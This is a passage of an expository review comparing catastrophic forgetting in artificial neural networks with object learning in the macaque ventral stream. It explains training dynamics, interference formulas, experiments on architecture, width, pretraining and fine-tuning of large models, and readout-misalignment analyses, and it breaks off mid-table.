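# Catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks and in primate vision

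## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison requires

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is a rapid, large loss of performance on earlier tasks when an artificial neural network trains on new ones. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs, and then trains only on cows and horses, will often confuse cats with dogs again or call them all horses. Monkeys, apes and people keep learning to recognise new things throughout life and don't seem to forget so drastically; a person who takes up birdwatching, for example, can still recognise cars.

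The usual contrast, as Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) state it in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, is that a network's performance on old tasks drops quickly once its training data change, whereas the primate visual system learns new tasks with no apparent loss of the old. The evidence about networks is much older and stronger. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained simple networks on one set of material and then on another. They called the loss "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than in people, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. Anthes and colleagues cite no experiment for the claim about primates and take the robustness of biological vision as given. They may well be right, but the size of the difference depends on what one measures and what each learner started with, and the standard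 experiment puts the network in a position that no adult monkey is ever in.

### Layers, weights and readouts

An image-recognition network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. The input is an image, represented as a grid of numbers that give the strength of each colour at each point. Every unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually with negative sums set to zero. Training changes the weights, so whatever the network retains from training is stored in them.

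Most research that compares networks with visual cortex has used the convolutional network, which Lindsay (2020) explains in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and produces a map of where a pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. A pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so the pattern's exact position matters less. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, and after several rounds the units respond to large and complicated patterns. The last layer has one unit per category, and the network's answer is the category whose unit has the highest value.

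The pattern of activity that an image *x* produces across a layer is the representation of the image at that layer, a list of numbers *h*(*x*). The readout is the final stage, which turns this list into a decision. For each category *k* it computes a score,

*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h*(*x*) + *b*ₖ,

which is a weighted sum of the activities plus a constant, and the highest score wins. The weights *w*ₖ suit one particular representation. If later training alters *h*(*x*) while *w*ₖ stays as it was, the answers can go wrong even though the new *h*(*x*) still separates cats from dogs perfectly well.

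Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of labelled images, and a formula called the loss yields a single number for how wrong the answers were. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step downhill:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇*L*(θ(old)).

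Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇*L* for the list of slopes and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this step thousands of times.

The loss *L* covers only the images in the current batch. Once the batches come from a new task, nothing in the rule keeps the weights near the values that worked for the old one, and the steps that improve the new task will probably move them away. This forgetting occurs under sequential training, in which the network finishes one task before starting the next and never returns to the first. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks under interleaved training, which mixes examples of the two, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

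### The ventral stream

In primates, the ventral stream does the corresponding work. It is a chain of cortical areas that starts at the back of the brain and runs along the temporal lobe. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Most detailed knowledge of this pathway comes from rhesus macaques. Kar and DiCarlo (2024), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, give three reasons: macaques recognise objects about as well as people do, experimenters can record from and disturb their neurons with a precision not feasible in humans, and their visual areas have established human counterparts.

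Further along the stream, neurons respond later, to larger parts of the scene and to more complicated things. Kar and DiCarlo give these rounded figures for the centre of gaze, where a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees:

| Area | Part of the visual field that drives one neuron | Delay after the image appears | Typical effective stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1 degree | 50 ms | edges and stripes at one angle |
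| V2 | 2 degrees | 60 ms | textures |
| V4 | 4 degrees | 70 ms | curves |
| IT | 10 degrees | 90 ms | faces, bodies and many mixtures of features |

The chain makes objects identifiable by a simple readout. In the retina or V1, the activity patterns for all the possible views of a car are so intermixed with those for a face that no weighted sum can separate them. In IT they are far enough apart that a weighted sum over a few hundred neurons, followed by a threshold, identifies the object even after a change of position, size or background. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, treat this sum as the job of a neuron further downstream that "looks down" on the IT population. A network's last layer does the same arithmetic. The readout from IT also works for objects the animal has never been trained on.

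The brain has no single last layer, though. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* traces one route from the front of IT through the perirhinal and entorhinal cortex to the hippocampus, which is essential to forming new memories. *A multi-pathway hypothesis for human visual fear signaling* lists other targets, including the parietal cortex and the amygdala. Any of these areas could hold part of a learned link between seeing something and acting on it. When a monkey learns that one new picture earns juice and another does not, much of the change may therefore lie outside the ventral stream, so it would be a mistake to attribute everything the animal retains to the visual cortex.

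### Why the models' forgetting matters

Forgetting is expensive for engineers because companies that want a large network to learn from new data often retrain it from scratch on the old and new data together.

The problem for a neuroscientist is different, because if a network is a hypothesis about the visual system, then a large difference in how the two learn is a failed prediction. Lindsay treats each block of filters and pooling as an approximation to one visual area. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) also found, in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, that a network optimised only to recognise objects predicted about half of the explainable variation in IT responses. Because of such results, Kar and DiCarlo call these networks the leading hypotheses about how the ventral stream recognises objects.

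Kar and DiCarlo limit the hypothesis to what the brain does with an image at the centre of gaze in the first 200 milliseconds, so one could reply that it was never about learning. To model that response, a researcher can train a network once, fix its weights and treat it as an adult visual system at one moment, however the weights were learned. This position is consistent, but adult visual systems keep learning, and a model that cannot learn a new object without getting worse at recognising old ones leaves out something the real system does all the time. Anthes and colleagues want a model that also covers learning, so they hold that the discrepancy in learning still needs an explanation.

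### Forgetting as a measured drop

In both kinds of learner, forgetting of a task A is a difference between two test scores:

forgetting of A = accuracy on A just after learning A − accuracy on A later, after learning something else.

If a learner scores 90 per cent on task A at first and 60 per cent after learning task B, its forgetting on A is 30 percentage points. Machine-learning researchers often reverse the sign and report this as a backward transfer of −30 points. Backward transfer is positive when learning B improves performance on A.

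The score should be read against chance performance. If A is a choice between two options, guessing yields 50 per cent, so a fall from 90 to 60 erases three quarters of what the learner had gained. A learner may also forget little because it has stopped learning. Van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case of a network that scores 0 per cent on the first task and 100 on the second. It has the same average as one that scores 100 and 0, though it has kept nothing and the other has learned nothing new. Because of this tension between keeping old knowledge and acquiring more, known as the stability-plasticity trade-off, a report of forgetting should always include how well the learner learned the new task.

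A monkey or a person forgets some things as time passes, whereas a network left alone for a year keeps exactly the same weights. So when an animal does worse on an old task after learning a new one, only part of the decline may come from the new learning. Psychologists call this part retroactive interference, and it is the closest human counterpart to catastrophic forgetting in networks. To isolate it, an experimenter needs a comparison group that waits equally long and learns nothing new in between.

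### Two kinds of test

The same training can look like mild or total forgetting, depending on what the examiner asks. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, illustrate this with a learner that studies cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later. In a task-incremental test the learner knows which lesson an item belongs to, so for a picture of a cat the question is "cat or dog?" In a class-incremental test nobody says, and the question becomes "cat, dog, cow or horse?" The learner must now tell cats from cows, which it never saw together. (The third type in the title keeps the possible answers the same and changes the circumstances, such as the lighting.)

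They then measured the effect on handwritten digits. A network with no protection against forgetting learned the ten digits as five pairs, one after another. When it was given the pair each test image came from, it averaged 84 per cent correct across the five pairs at the end of training. When it had to choose among all ten digits, a network of the same basic design ended at 20 per cent, the score for getting the last pair right and everything else wrong. Networks that trained on all the digits together reached at least 98 per cent on either test.

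Knowing the task also allows an easy way to avoid forgetting entirely, which is to train a separate network for each task. Van de Ven and colleagues did this with a small network for each pair, and the networks scored 99.6 per cent, but nothing learned on one pair can help with another.

### The monkey and the random network

Suppose an adult macaque learns to tell apart one set of unfamiliar shapes, A, and then another set, B. A network that starts from random weights does the same. Afterwards, only the monkey can still tell the shapes in A apart. This result would not show that the monkey's cortex contains some protection against forgetting that the network lacks, because the two learners differ in too many other ways.

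The most obvious difference is prior knowledge. The monkey has spent years looking at the world, and its IT cortex already separates objects the monkey has never trained on. To learn A, the monkey may need little more than a new readout from this existing representation, which can stay unchanged, and another readout for B. The network has to learn even its edge filters from A, and training on B then changes them. Pretraining the network on a large and varied collection of photographs makes the comparison fairer, although it only roughly substitutes for the monkey's years of visual experience. Anthes and colleagues list pretraining among the factors known to influence forgetting.

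An animal may also keep seeing old items while it learns new ones. In the standard network experiment, the first task never returns, but a monkey sees faces, food and cage-mates every day between sessions. This is in effect interleaved training, so the monkey's continued ability to recognize them is weak evidence that it resists forgetting. Shapes that exist only in the laboratory make a better test, provided the experimenter doesn't show them again while the monkey learns new ones. Even a retest can affect the result, because a rewarded trial on an old shape also retrains the monkey on it.

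A fair comparison also has to account for how similar the tasks are. Learning one task can help with another that relies on the same features, but tasks that require different responses to nearly the same image will push the same weights in opposite directions. Van de Ven and colleagues report one view from cognitive science that unrelated material should interfere less, since different parts of a network may store it. A monkey that learned about coloured shapes and then about moving dots has not faced the same challenge as a network that learned ten sets of similar photographs in a row. Tasks that are similar for a network may also not be similar for a monkey.

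The macaque probably also knew which task it was doing. If the screen shows two shapes from A and the animal picks one, the display has narrowed the choice to that pair, so the test is close to a task-incremental one. Comparing the monkey's result with a network's class-incremental score would mean comparing results from two different kinds of test, and with the digits that difference alone changed the score by more than 60 percentage points.

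Finally, memory can survive without showing in behaviour. This is easy to check in a network. The researcher freezes the representation, trains a new readout on the old task, called a diagnostic readout, and measures how much accuracy returns. Anthes and colleagues did this and recovered much of the accuracy that seemed lost. The nearest equivalents in an animal are to test whether it relearns the old task faster than it first learned it, or to record from its neurons and fit a readout to their activity. Recordings may also show that the animal's representation has changed even though its behaviour is steady, because its readout can change to match. A fair comparison therefore pairs the monkey's choices with the answers from the network's original readout, and a readout fitted to the monkey's neurons with a diagnostic readout of the network.

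## Training experiments: how fast networks forget and what makes it worse

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting with sums rather than pictures. They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" addition facts, such as 4 + 1 = 5, until it answered all of them correctly, and then on the 17 "twos", such as 4 + 2 = 6. After five trials on the twos, the network got only 20 per cent of the ones right. This fell to 1 per cent after ten trials and to zero after 15. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in several kinds of network and with several input sizes, so the result did not depend on one design.

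The networks of that time had a single layer between input and output. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) tested newer training methods on networks with two such layers. They used three pairs of tasks: recognising handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in one way and then in another; judging whether reviews of one type of product were favourable and then doing the same for another type; and judging reviews and then recognising digits. These networks still had to trade accuracy on the old task against accuracy on the new one. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, always gave the best compromise, perhaps partly because it works well with larger networks.

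A common test splits CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, into two tasks of five categories each. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) reports that ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, loses close to 40 percentage points of accuracy on the first task while learning the second. The test is task-incremental, so the network forgets this much even when it is told which task each image belongs to, which makes the categories easier to tell apart.

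### Why learning one item changes the answer to another

The cause is visible in a single unit whose answer to an input *x* is the weighted sum *w* · *x*. Suppose the unit has already learned an item A with input *a*, and now trains on an item B with input *b*. Its error on B is *e* = target − *w* · *b*. If the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δ*w* = η *e* *b*,

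and so the answer to A changes by

Δ(*w* · *a*) = η *e* (*a* · *b*).

That is the learning rate times the error on B times the inner product of the two inputs. The inner product is found by multiplying the inputs number by number and adding up the results, so it measures how much they overlap.

Let the weights be (0.5, 0.5) and let A be (1, 1), so the unit correctly outputs 1 for A. Now it has to output −1 for B. The table compares a B that overlaps with A to one that does not.

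| | B = (1, 0) | B = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product with A | 1 | 0 |
| Answer to B before training | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error on B | −1.5 | −1 |
| Learning rate that fixes B in one step | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weights afterwards | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| Answer to A afterwards | −0.5 | 1 |

Smaller steps would end at the same weights, because every step moves them along *b*. In the overlapping case, the unit forgets A even though the weights (−1, 2) would give the correct output for both items, 1 for A and −1 for B. Gradient descent doesn't find these weights because A no longer contributes to the loss, so it goes to the nearest weights that solve B.

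Some trace of A survives in this example because a single item only partly determines the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that some older methods, such as the support vector machine, always finish training at the same weights, whatever weights they start from. If such a system trains on a second task, it forgets the first completely, except where the two tasks agree.

In a deep network, the slopes that backpropagation computes take the place of the inputs. Let *f*(*a*) be the network's answer to A and ∇*f*(*a*) the list of how much that answer would change if each weight grew slightly. For a small step on B,

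Δ*f*(*a*) ≈ η *e* (∇*f*(*a*) · ∇*f*(*b*)).

For a single unit, the slopes are the inputs, which gives the earlier formula again. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) split this overlap into one term per layer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the activity patterns the two images send into the layer by the similarity of the layer's influence on the two answers. Two images therefore interfere when they activate the same units and those units affect both answers. An edge filter used to recognize both cats and horses meets both conditions.

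Sharing weights can also help, since a change that B needs may also improve A, an effect called transfer. The formula only holds for one small step, though. The slopes change during training, so one can't predict the forgetting after thousands of steps from a single measurement of the overlap at the start.

### Task similarity

Similar tasks overlap more, but they also tend to need similar changes. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports two results that at first seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, and then trained on a second pair. It forgot less if the second pair were also objects than if they were animals. In another experiment, the network first learned four categories, two of animals and two of objects, and then trained on two new object categories. It forgot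 the old object categories more than the animal ones.

They argue that forgetting is worst when tasks are moderately similar in the network's own representation. Training on ships and trucks alone doesn't push the network to represent animals differently from objects. Any later pair of categories then overlaps with the first, though animals match it less well than other objects do. Training on all four categories does separate animals from objects, so later training on objects hardly affects the network's answers about animals.

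They also analyzed a simplified case in which only the readout changes during the second task. If the two tasks' representations don't overlap, the network's answers on the first task stay the same. If the tasks are identical, the second is just more practice. Forgetting can therefore occur only between these extremes. To test this, they blended the images and labels of a new task with those of the old one in varying proportions, and forgetting did peak at an intermediate blend. But a blend of mostly old images also rehearses the old task, so this experiment probably understates the forgetting between tasks that are very similar but separate.

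### Width

A wider layer has more units, which might allow two tasks to use different ones. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, tested this on handwritten digits that they rotated by a further 22.5 degrees for each of five tasks. When they increased the width from 32 units to 2,048, average forgetting fell from 36.9 to 26.7 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 categories, they made a convolutional network eight times as wide, and forgetting over 20 tasks fell from 37.3 to 29.4 points. Adding more layers did not help. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so they did not forget less just because they had learned less. As width grew, the slopes for different tasks came closer to being at right angles, which means they overlapped less.

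These gains are modest for so much extra width, and other researchers did not find them. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu varied the number of weights about tenfold and saw almost no effect. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that training to high accuracy increases forgetting and that the networks people use in practice are not wide enough to avoid it.

Graldi and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. With the usual way of scaling weights and learning rates, a wider network changes its internal features less during training, a regime called lazy. The benefit of width disappeared when they used a scaling that keeps the features changing equally at any width, so width itself probably doesn't protect the old task. Long training also changes the features more, which would explain the conflict, since Mirzadeh and colleagues trained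 for only five passes through each task, while Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu trained for 30, until the networks made no errors on the training images. A network forgets less if its features change less, but it also learns fewer new ones. On CIFAR-10, Graldi and colleagues got the best final accuracy with a small but nonzero amount of feature change.

### Architecture

Network design affects forgetting more than width does. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, trained many designs from random weights on the same 20 CIFAR-100 tasks. The test was task-incremental, with five categories per task, so guessing scores 20 per cent. In the table, a ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, and a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

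| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy just after learning (%) | Average forgetting (points) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional, narrow | 0.3 | 74.1 | 12.6 | 62.2 |
| Simple convolutional, wide | 26.9 | 81.0 | 4.7 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 74.9 | 36.8 | 45.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 67.8 | 9.5 | 56.2 |
| WideResNet-10-10 | 7.7 | 86.7 | 31.7 | 56.8 |
| Vision transformer, small | 8.8 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
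| Vision transformer, large | 30.7 | 67.4 | 12.2 | 60.4 |

ResNet-18 lost about two thirds of its above-chance performance, while the wide simple network lost less than a tenth. The narrow simple network learned about as well as ResNet-18 with far fewer weights and forgot a third as much. Some of the other differences reflect a trade-off between learning new tasks and remembering old ones. The WideResNet learned new tasks best but forgot heavily, and ResNet-50 forgot little but also learned less.

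The pattern was similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, which Mirzadeh and colleagues split into ten tasks of 100 categories. The largest simple network forgot 2.8 points and a WideResNet 21.7, although the WideResNet had learned each task much better, with 85.8 per cent accuracy against 70.3. In ResNet-18, some of the forgetting comes from the layer that averages each feature over the whole image just before the readout. When they removed this layer, the network did about as well on CIFAR-100 as the original did when rehearsing 1,000 stored old images.

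A figure such as "networks lose 40 points" therefore applies to one network design under one training schedule. Comparisons between monkeys and networks need to specify the network, because the choice can change the result severalfold.

### Pretraining and model size

All the networks so far started from random weights. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer instead started with networks already trained on about 14 million photographs in roughly 26,000 categories, then trained them on the two halves of CIFAR-10 in sequence. A vision transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first half, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. On ten successive CIFAR-100 tasks, the larger one lost 1.8 points per task on average and 2.9 at worst.

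Pretrained networks also start out better at the first task, but that doesn't fully explain why they forget less. When researchers stopped the first task's training early in pretrained ResNets, so that their accuracy matched that of ResNets trained from scratch, the pretrained ones still forgot less. Larger networks forgot less only if they were pretrained, since large networks trained from scratch forgot roughly as much as small ones.

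Larger networks also forgot less on house numbers and clip art, which look less like the pretraining photographs than CIFAR's cats and trucks do. For vision transformers, however, forgetting decreased more slowly with size on these images than on pet breeds or flowers. Larger networks also forgot less when the test did not identify which task each image came from.

Two explanations have some support. In the pretrained networks, the representations of different categories overlapped less, which, according to the formula above, should reduce interference. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes another explanation, from Mehta and colleagues (2023), that pretraining leaves the weights in a flat region of the loss, where changing them by a given amount raises the loss less.

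The effect of pretraining matters most for the comparison with primates because it suggests that prior experience accounts for much of the classic contrast between primates and networks. But pretraining's protection against forgetting can fade. *Transfer without Forgetting* (2022) trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on a sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks and found that it soon forgot the pretraining itself. Its later layers became worse at separating the original photographs, and only the first new task benefited fully from the pretraining.

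### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Large models with far more pretraining still forget heavily under ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new material. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. Qwen3-VL-4B is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. They chose recent and unfamiliar material because a model may already have been trained on older test sets during pretraining, which would hide forgetting.

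The model scored about 35 per cent on these tasks before any fine-tuning. With supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce given answers, it averaged 62.8 per cent on each task just after learning it. By the end of the sequence its average had fallen to 40.3 per cent, so it had lost about four fifths of its gains. This final average includes the last task, which no later training could have disrupted. The model's average on 11 general tests also fell, from 59.5 to 44.9 per cent.

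Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Luo and colleagues found that it reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. With the best standard method, accuracy still fell from 70.1 to 55.9 per cent, a loss of about two fifths of the gains.

Training on robot data can do even more damage. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a Qwen3-VL model trained only on recorded robot movements fell from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent on a test that asks whether a given object is in a picture. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. The collapse therefore doesn't show that it could no longer see the objects. Mixing in an equal amount of general question-answering data didn't prevent the decline.

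The loss also depends on which weights change. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, taught vision-language models five skills, including counting, bird identification and reading clocks, and watched their scores on eight unrelated tests. Training the whole language part of the model improved the new skills by 31.8 points and lowered the unrelated scores by 23.3. When they trained only the weights that control how information moves between parts of the input, the gain was 24.9 points and the loss 0.6. Some of the lost ability came back when the model learned another skill, so the information had probably not gone. (Whether forgetting destroys information or misplaces the readout is a question for measurements inside the network.)

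Robot models that receive camera images and a written instruction have shown the mildest forgetting so far. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained such models on a series of object-handling tasks and measured less than 2 points of forgetting without rehearsal. They combined a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning and low-rank adaptation, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. All three mattered. Forgetting rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning, and to 40.9 points without low-rank adaptation.

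Hu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it can only strengthen actions the model already sometimes takes, whereas supervised training can push it towards actions it would almost never take. The tasks were also fairly similar, with the same arm moving objects in all of them, and the instruction identified the task. Both features of the setup make forgetting less likely, so the result does not contradict the larger losses that Luo and colleagues found on more varied material.

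A small amount of old data can have a similar effect. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested two pretrained robot models that learned ten tasks by imitating demonstrations. The models resisted forgetting only when they trained on some of the old demonstrations again. Without them, success on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. When training on each new task included a fifth of the old demonstrations, the loss was practically zero. With 2 per cent, it was roughly 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for small models trained from scratch.

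It isn't clear that still larger models would do better. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights that learned to answer science questions through supervised training. The larger models began with better general abilities, but reaching high accuracy on the new task reduced those abilities by about as much in all three.

Large pretrained models still forget catastrophically when supervised training changes most of their weights and the old material never returns. The same kind of model can lose almost nothing or nearly everything, depending on how people train it. The evidence that forgetting is rapid is weaker for these models than it was for the network McCloskey and Cohen studied in 1989. They tested their network every few trials, while most recent figures come from tests at the end of each task, which don't show how quickly the loss happened.

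### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also undergo loss of plasticity, a decline in their ability to learn new things as training goes on. Researchers can measure it by comparing how well a network with a long training history and a fresh network of the same design learn the same task. Forgetting lowers scores on old tasks, while loss of plasticity lowers scores on new ones, and a network can have both problems.

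In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) studied a related effect, in which early training impairs later learning. They first trained some networks on pictures with random labels, which contain nothing useful to learn, and others on the real task. They then trained both groups for much longer on the same mix, mostly the real task with some randomly labelled pictures. Small networks that had started with random labels never caught up, even though networks of that size can learn the real task well. In large networks, the gap almost vanished.

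The small networks were worse at learning the new material even though they had also forgotten the old, scoring poorly on the random labels by the end. A network can therefore lose memory without gaining flexibility, so the stability-plasticity trade-off is not a simple exchange. Harwani and Zheng suggest that small networks have to reuse units that the early data had shaped. In line with this, the units most active for the early pictures and for the later task overlapped more in small networks than in large ones.

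Harwani and Zheng then repeated the comparison with language models of 100 million to 1 billion weights. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish were worse at English than models that trained on English throughout. This evidence is weaker, because the second group had seen about twice as much English. Harwani and Zheng argue that each half was long enough for learning to level off, but a comparison with equal amounts of English would be more conclusive.

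## Measurements inside networks: lost information or a misplaced readout

Later training can mix up a network's representations of the old categories, or only move them away from the old readout. The network's answers on the old task can be equally bad in either case.

Suppose a layer has two units, and its average activity is (1, 0) for cats and (−1, 0) for dogs. A readout with weights (1, 0) gives cats an average score of 1 and dogs −1, and a positive score means "cat". If later training rotates all the activity by 90 degrees, the averages move to (0, 1) for cats and (0, −1) for dogs. The old readout now gives both averages a score of 0, so it does no better than guessing. A readout with weights (0, 1) would separate cats from dogs perfectly, provided the activity for each image is close to the average for its category. After a rotation of 180 degrees, the old readout would label every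 cat a dog, even though no information had been lost. But if training had moved both averages to (0, 1), no readout could tell them apart.

### Dividing up the loss

Anthes and colleagues measured how much of a real network's forgetting came from lost information and how much from a misplaced readout. They pretrained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then trained it on ten tasks in sequence, each with ten of the CIFAR-100 categories. Each task had its own readout, which stayed fixed once training on that task ended. They ran the procedure five times and assigned categories to tasks at random, so that the result would not depend on an unlucky order of similar tasks.

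After each task, they measured accuracy on the earlier ones in three ways. The original readout gives the usual forgetting score. The diagnostic readout shows how well a weighted sum can still separate the old categories. The third measure, Procrustes alignment, keeps the original readout and moves the representation back towards it. It finds the rotation *R*, scale *s* and shift *v* that minimise

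Σ |*s* *R* *h*ₜ(*x*) + *v* − *h*₀(*x*)|²

over the old task's images, where *h*₀ is the representation just after learning the task and *h*ₜ the representation *t* tasks later. In the two-unit example, *R* turns the activity back by 90 degrees and the old readout works again.

Alignment can't undo every change. If cats drift towards horses while dogs stay put, the pattern has changed shape, and no rotation, shift or uniform rescaling will restore it. A new readout may still cope, because it can draw its boundaries in new places. Writing O, P and D for the accuracy of the original readout, the original readout after alignment, and the diagnostic readout, the loss divides into three parts:

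O(0) − O(*t*) ≈ [D(0) − D(*t*)] + [D(*t*) − P(*t*)] + [P(*t*) − O(*t*)].

The first bracket is information that no linear readout can recover. The second comes from changes in shape and the third from movement that kept the shape, and these two together are the readout misalignment.

Misalignment was the largest component. The original readouts lost accuracy rapidly, while the diagnostic readouts lost much less. Alignment closed about half of this gap, so about half of the misalignment was rigid movement or rescaling and the rest was deformation. Widening the last hidden layer reduced all the components, although wider networks did not initially learn the tasks any better.

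A diagnostic readout might do well only because the network had already learned useful features from earlier tasks. To check this, Anthes and colleagues also trained diagnostic readouts for tasks the network had not yet trained on. Features from earlier tasks did help, but accuracy on a task jumped once the network trained on it, and stayed above its earlier level while the network trained on later tasks. They concluded that the network had kept some of what it learned from the task, and that engineers might deal with forgetting by correcting the readouts instead of restricting what the network learns.

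### Where in the network the change happens

Earlier work had located most of the change near the output. Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained three types of network on one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other, and compared each layer's activity before and after the second task. Activity barely changed in the early layers but changed a great deal in the late ones. Freezing the earliest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it. When they trained the whole network and then reset some layers to their weights from before the second task, resetting the last layers restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the earliest.

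They also trained a new linear readout on the network's internal activity after forgetting and, as a control, another on the activity of an untrained network. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first task, where chance is 20 per cent.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| After the second task | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| New readout, after the second task | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
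| New readout on an untrained network | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

This recovery somewhat understates the forgetting, because the new readout could draw on early layers that had hardly changed, and it relied on them more after forgetting than before. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, fitted a separate readout to each part of a ResNet on the same pair of tasks. The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85 to 64 per cent. The accuracy of a new readout from the last block fell only from 85.8 to 80.1 per cent, and readouts from earlier blocks lost about a point at most. So some information disappeared near the output, but much less than the drop in the network's own accuracy suggests.

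On a longer sequence of ten tasks, each with ten CIFAR-100 categories, Davari and colleagues found a larger gap. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2 to 20.8 per cent, and a diagnostic readout brought it back to 64.8. In a network four times as wide, the original readout ended at almost the same level, 21.2 per cent, but the diagnostic readout reached 70.5. This may be one reason Ramasesh and colleagues, who measured the benefit of width only at the output, saw so little of it. The result fits less well with Anthes and colleagues' finding that width also reduces misalignment, though they widened only the last hidden layer.

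Part of the disturbance comes from the new task's readout. Its weights are random at first, so training initially makes large, poorly directed changes to the layers below. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained only the new readout for up to five passes through the data before letting the rest of the network change, the network forgot less and learned the new task about as well.

Evidence from relearning supports the same conclusion as the diagnostic readouts. When Ramasesh and colleagues retrained a network on its first task, its performance recovered quickly. A ResNet even ended up better at that task than one that had trained on it the whole time.

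### Changes that cannot affect the old readout

If most of the damage is misalignment, it should matter in which direction the activity moves. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, worked this out for networks with a separate, fixed readout per task. The directions that a readout's weights *w*ₖ for all the categories span together are its range, and all the directions at right angles to them form its null space. Let the columns of *C* be perpendicular unit vectors that span the range, and let the columns of *N* do the same for the null space. Any change in activity, written as a row of numbers Δ*h*, is then exactly the sum of two parts:

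Δ*h* = Δ*h* *CC*′ + Δ*h* *NN*′,

where the prime swaps rows and columns. The score for category *k* changes by *w*ₖ · Δ*h*. Since *w*ₖ is at right angles to everything in the null space, *w*ₖ · (Δ*h* *NN*′) = 0. Only the first part can alter the scores, so only the first part can cause forgetting.

In the two-unit example, the rotation changes the average cat by (−1, 1). With the readout (1, 0), this change splits into (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The first part lowers the cat's score from 1 to 0. The second doesn't affect the old readout, and it allows a new readout to tell cats from dogs. But change within the range isn't always harmful. A move from (1, 0) to (3, 0) raises the score without changing the answer.

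The null space is usually large. In the main experiment, the last hidden layer had 128 units and the first task had ten categories, so the range had at most ten dimensions and the null space at least 118.

Anthes and colleagues used this division to compare five methods of reducing forgetting. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten groups of CIFAR-100 categories, and varied how strongly each method protected old tasks. They measured stability as the final accuracy on the first task and plasticity as the accuracy on the last. The table shows the results at settings that gave high stability.

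| Method | What it does | Change in activity | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks | restricted in both range and null space | reduced |
| Synaptic intelligence | applies a similar penalty, but estimates each weight's importance in the course of training | restricted in both | reduced more than with EWC |
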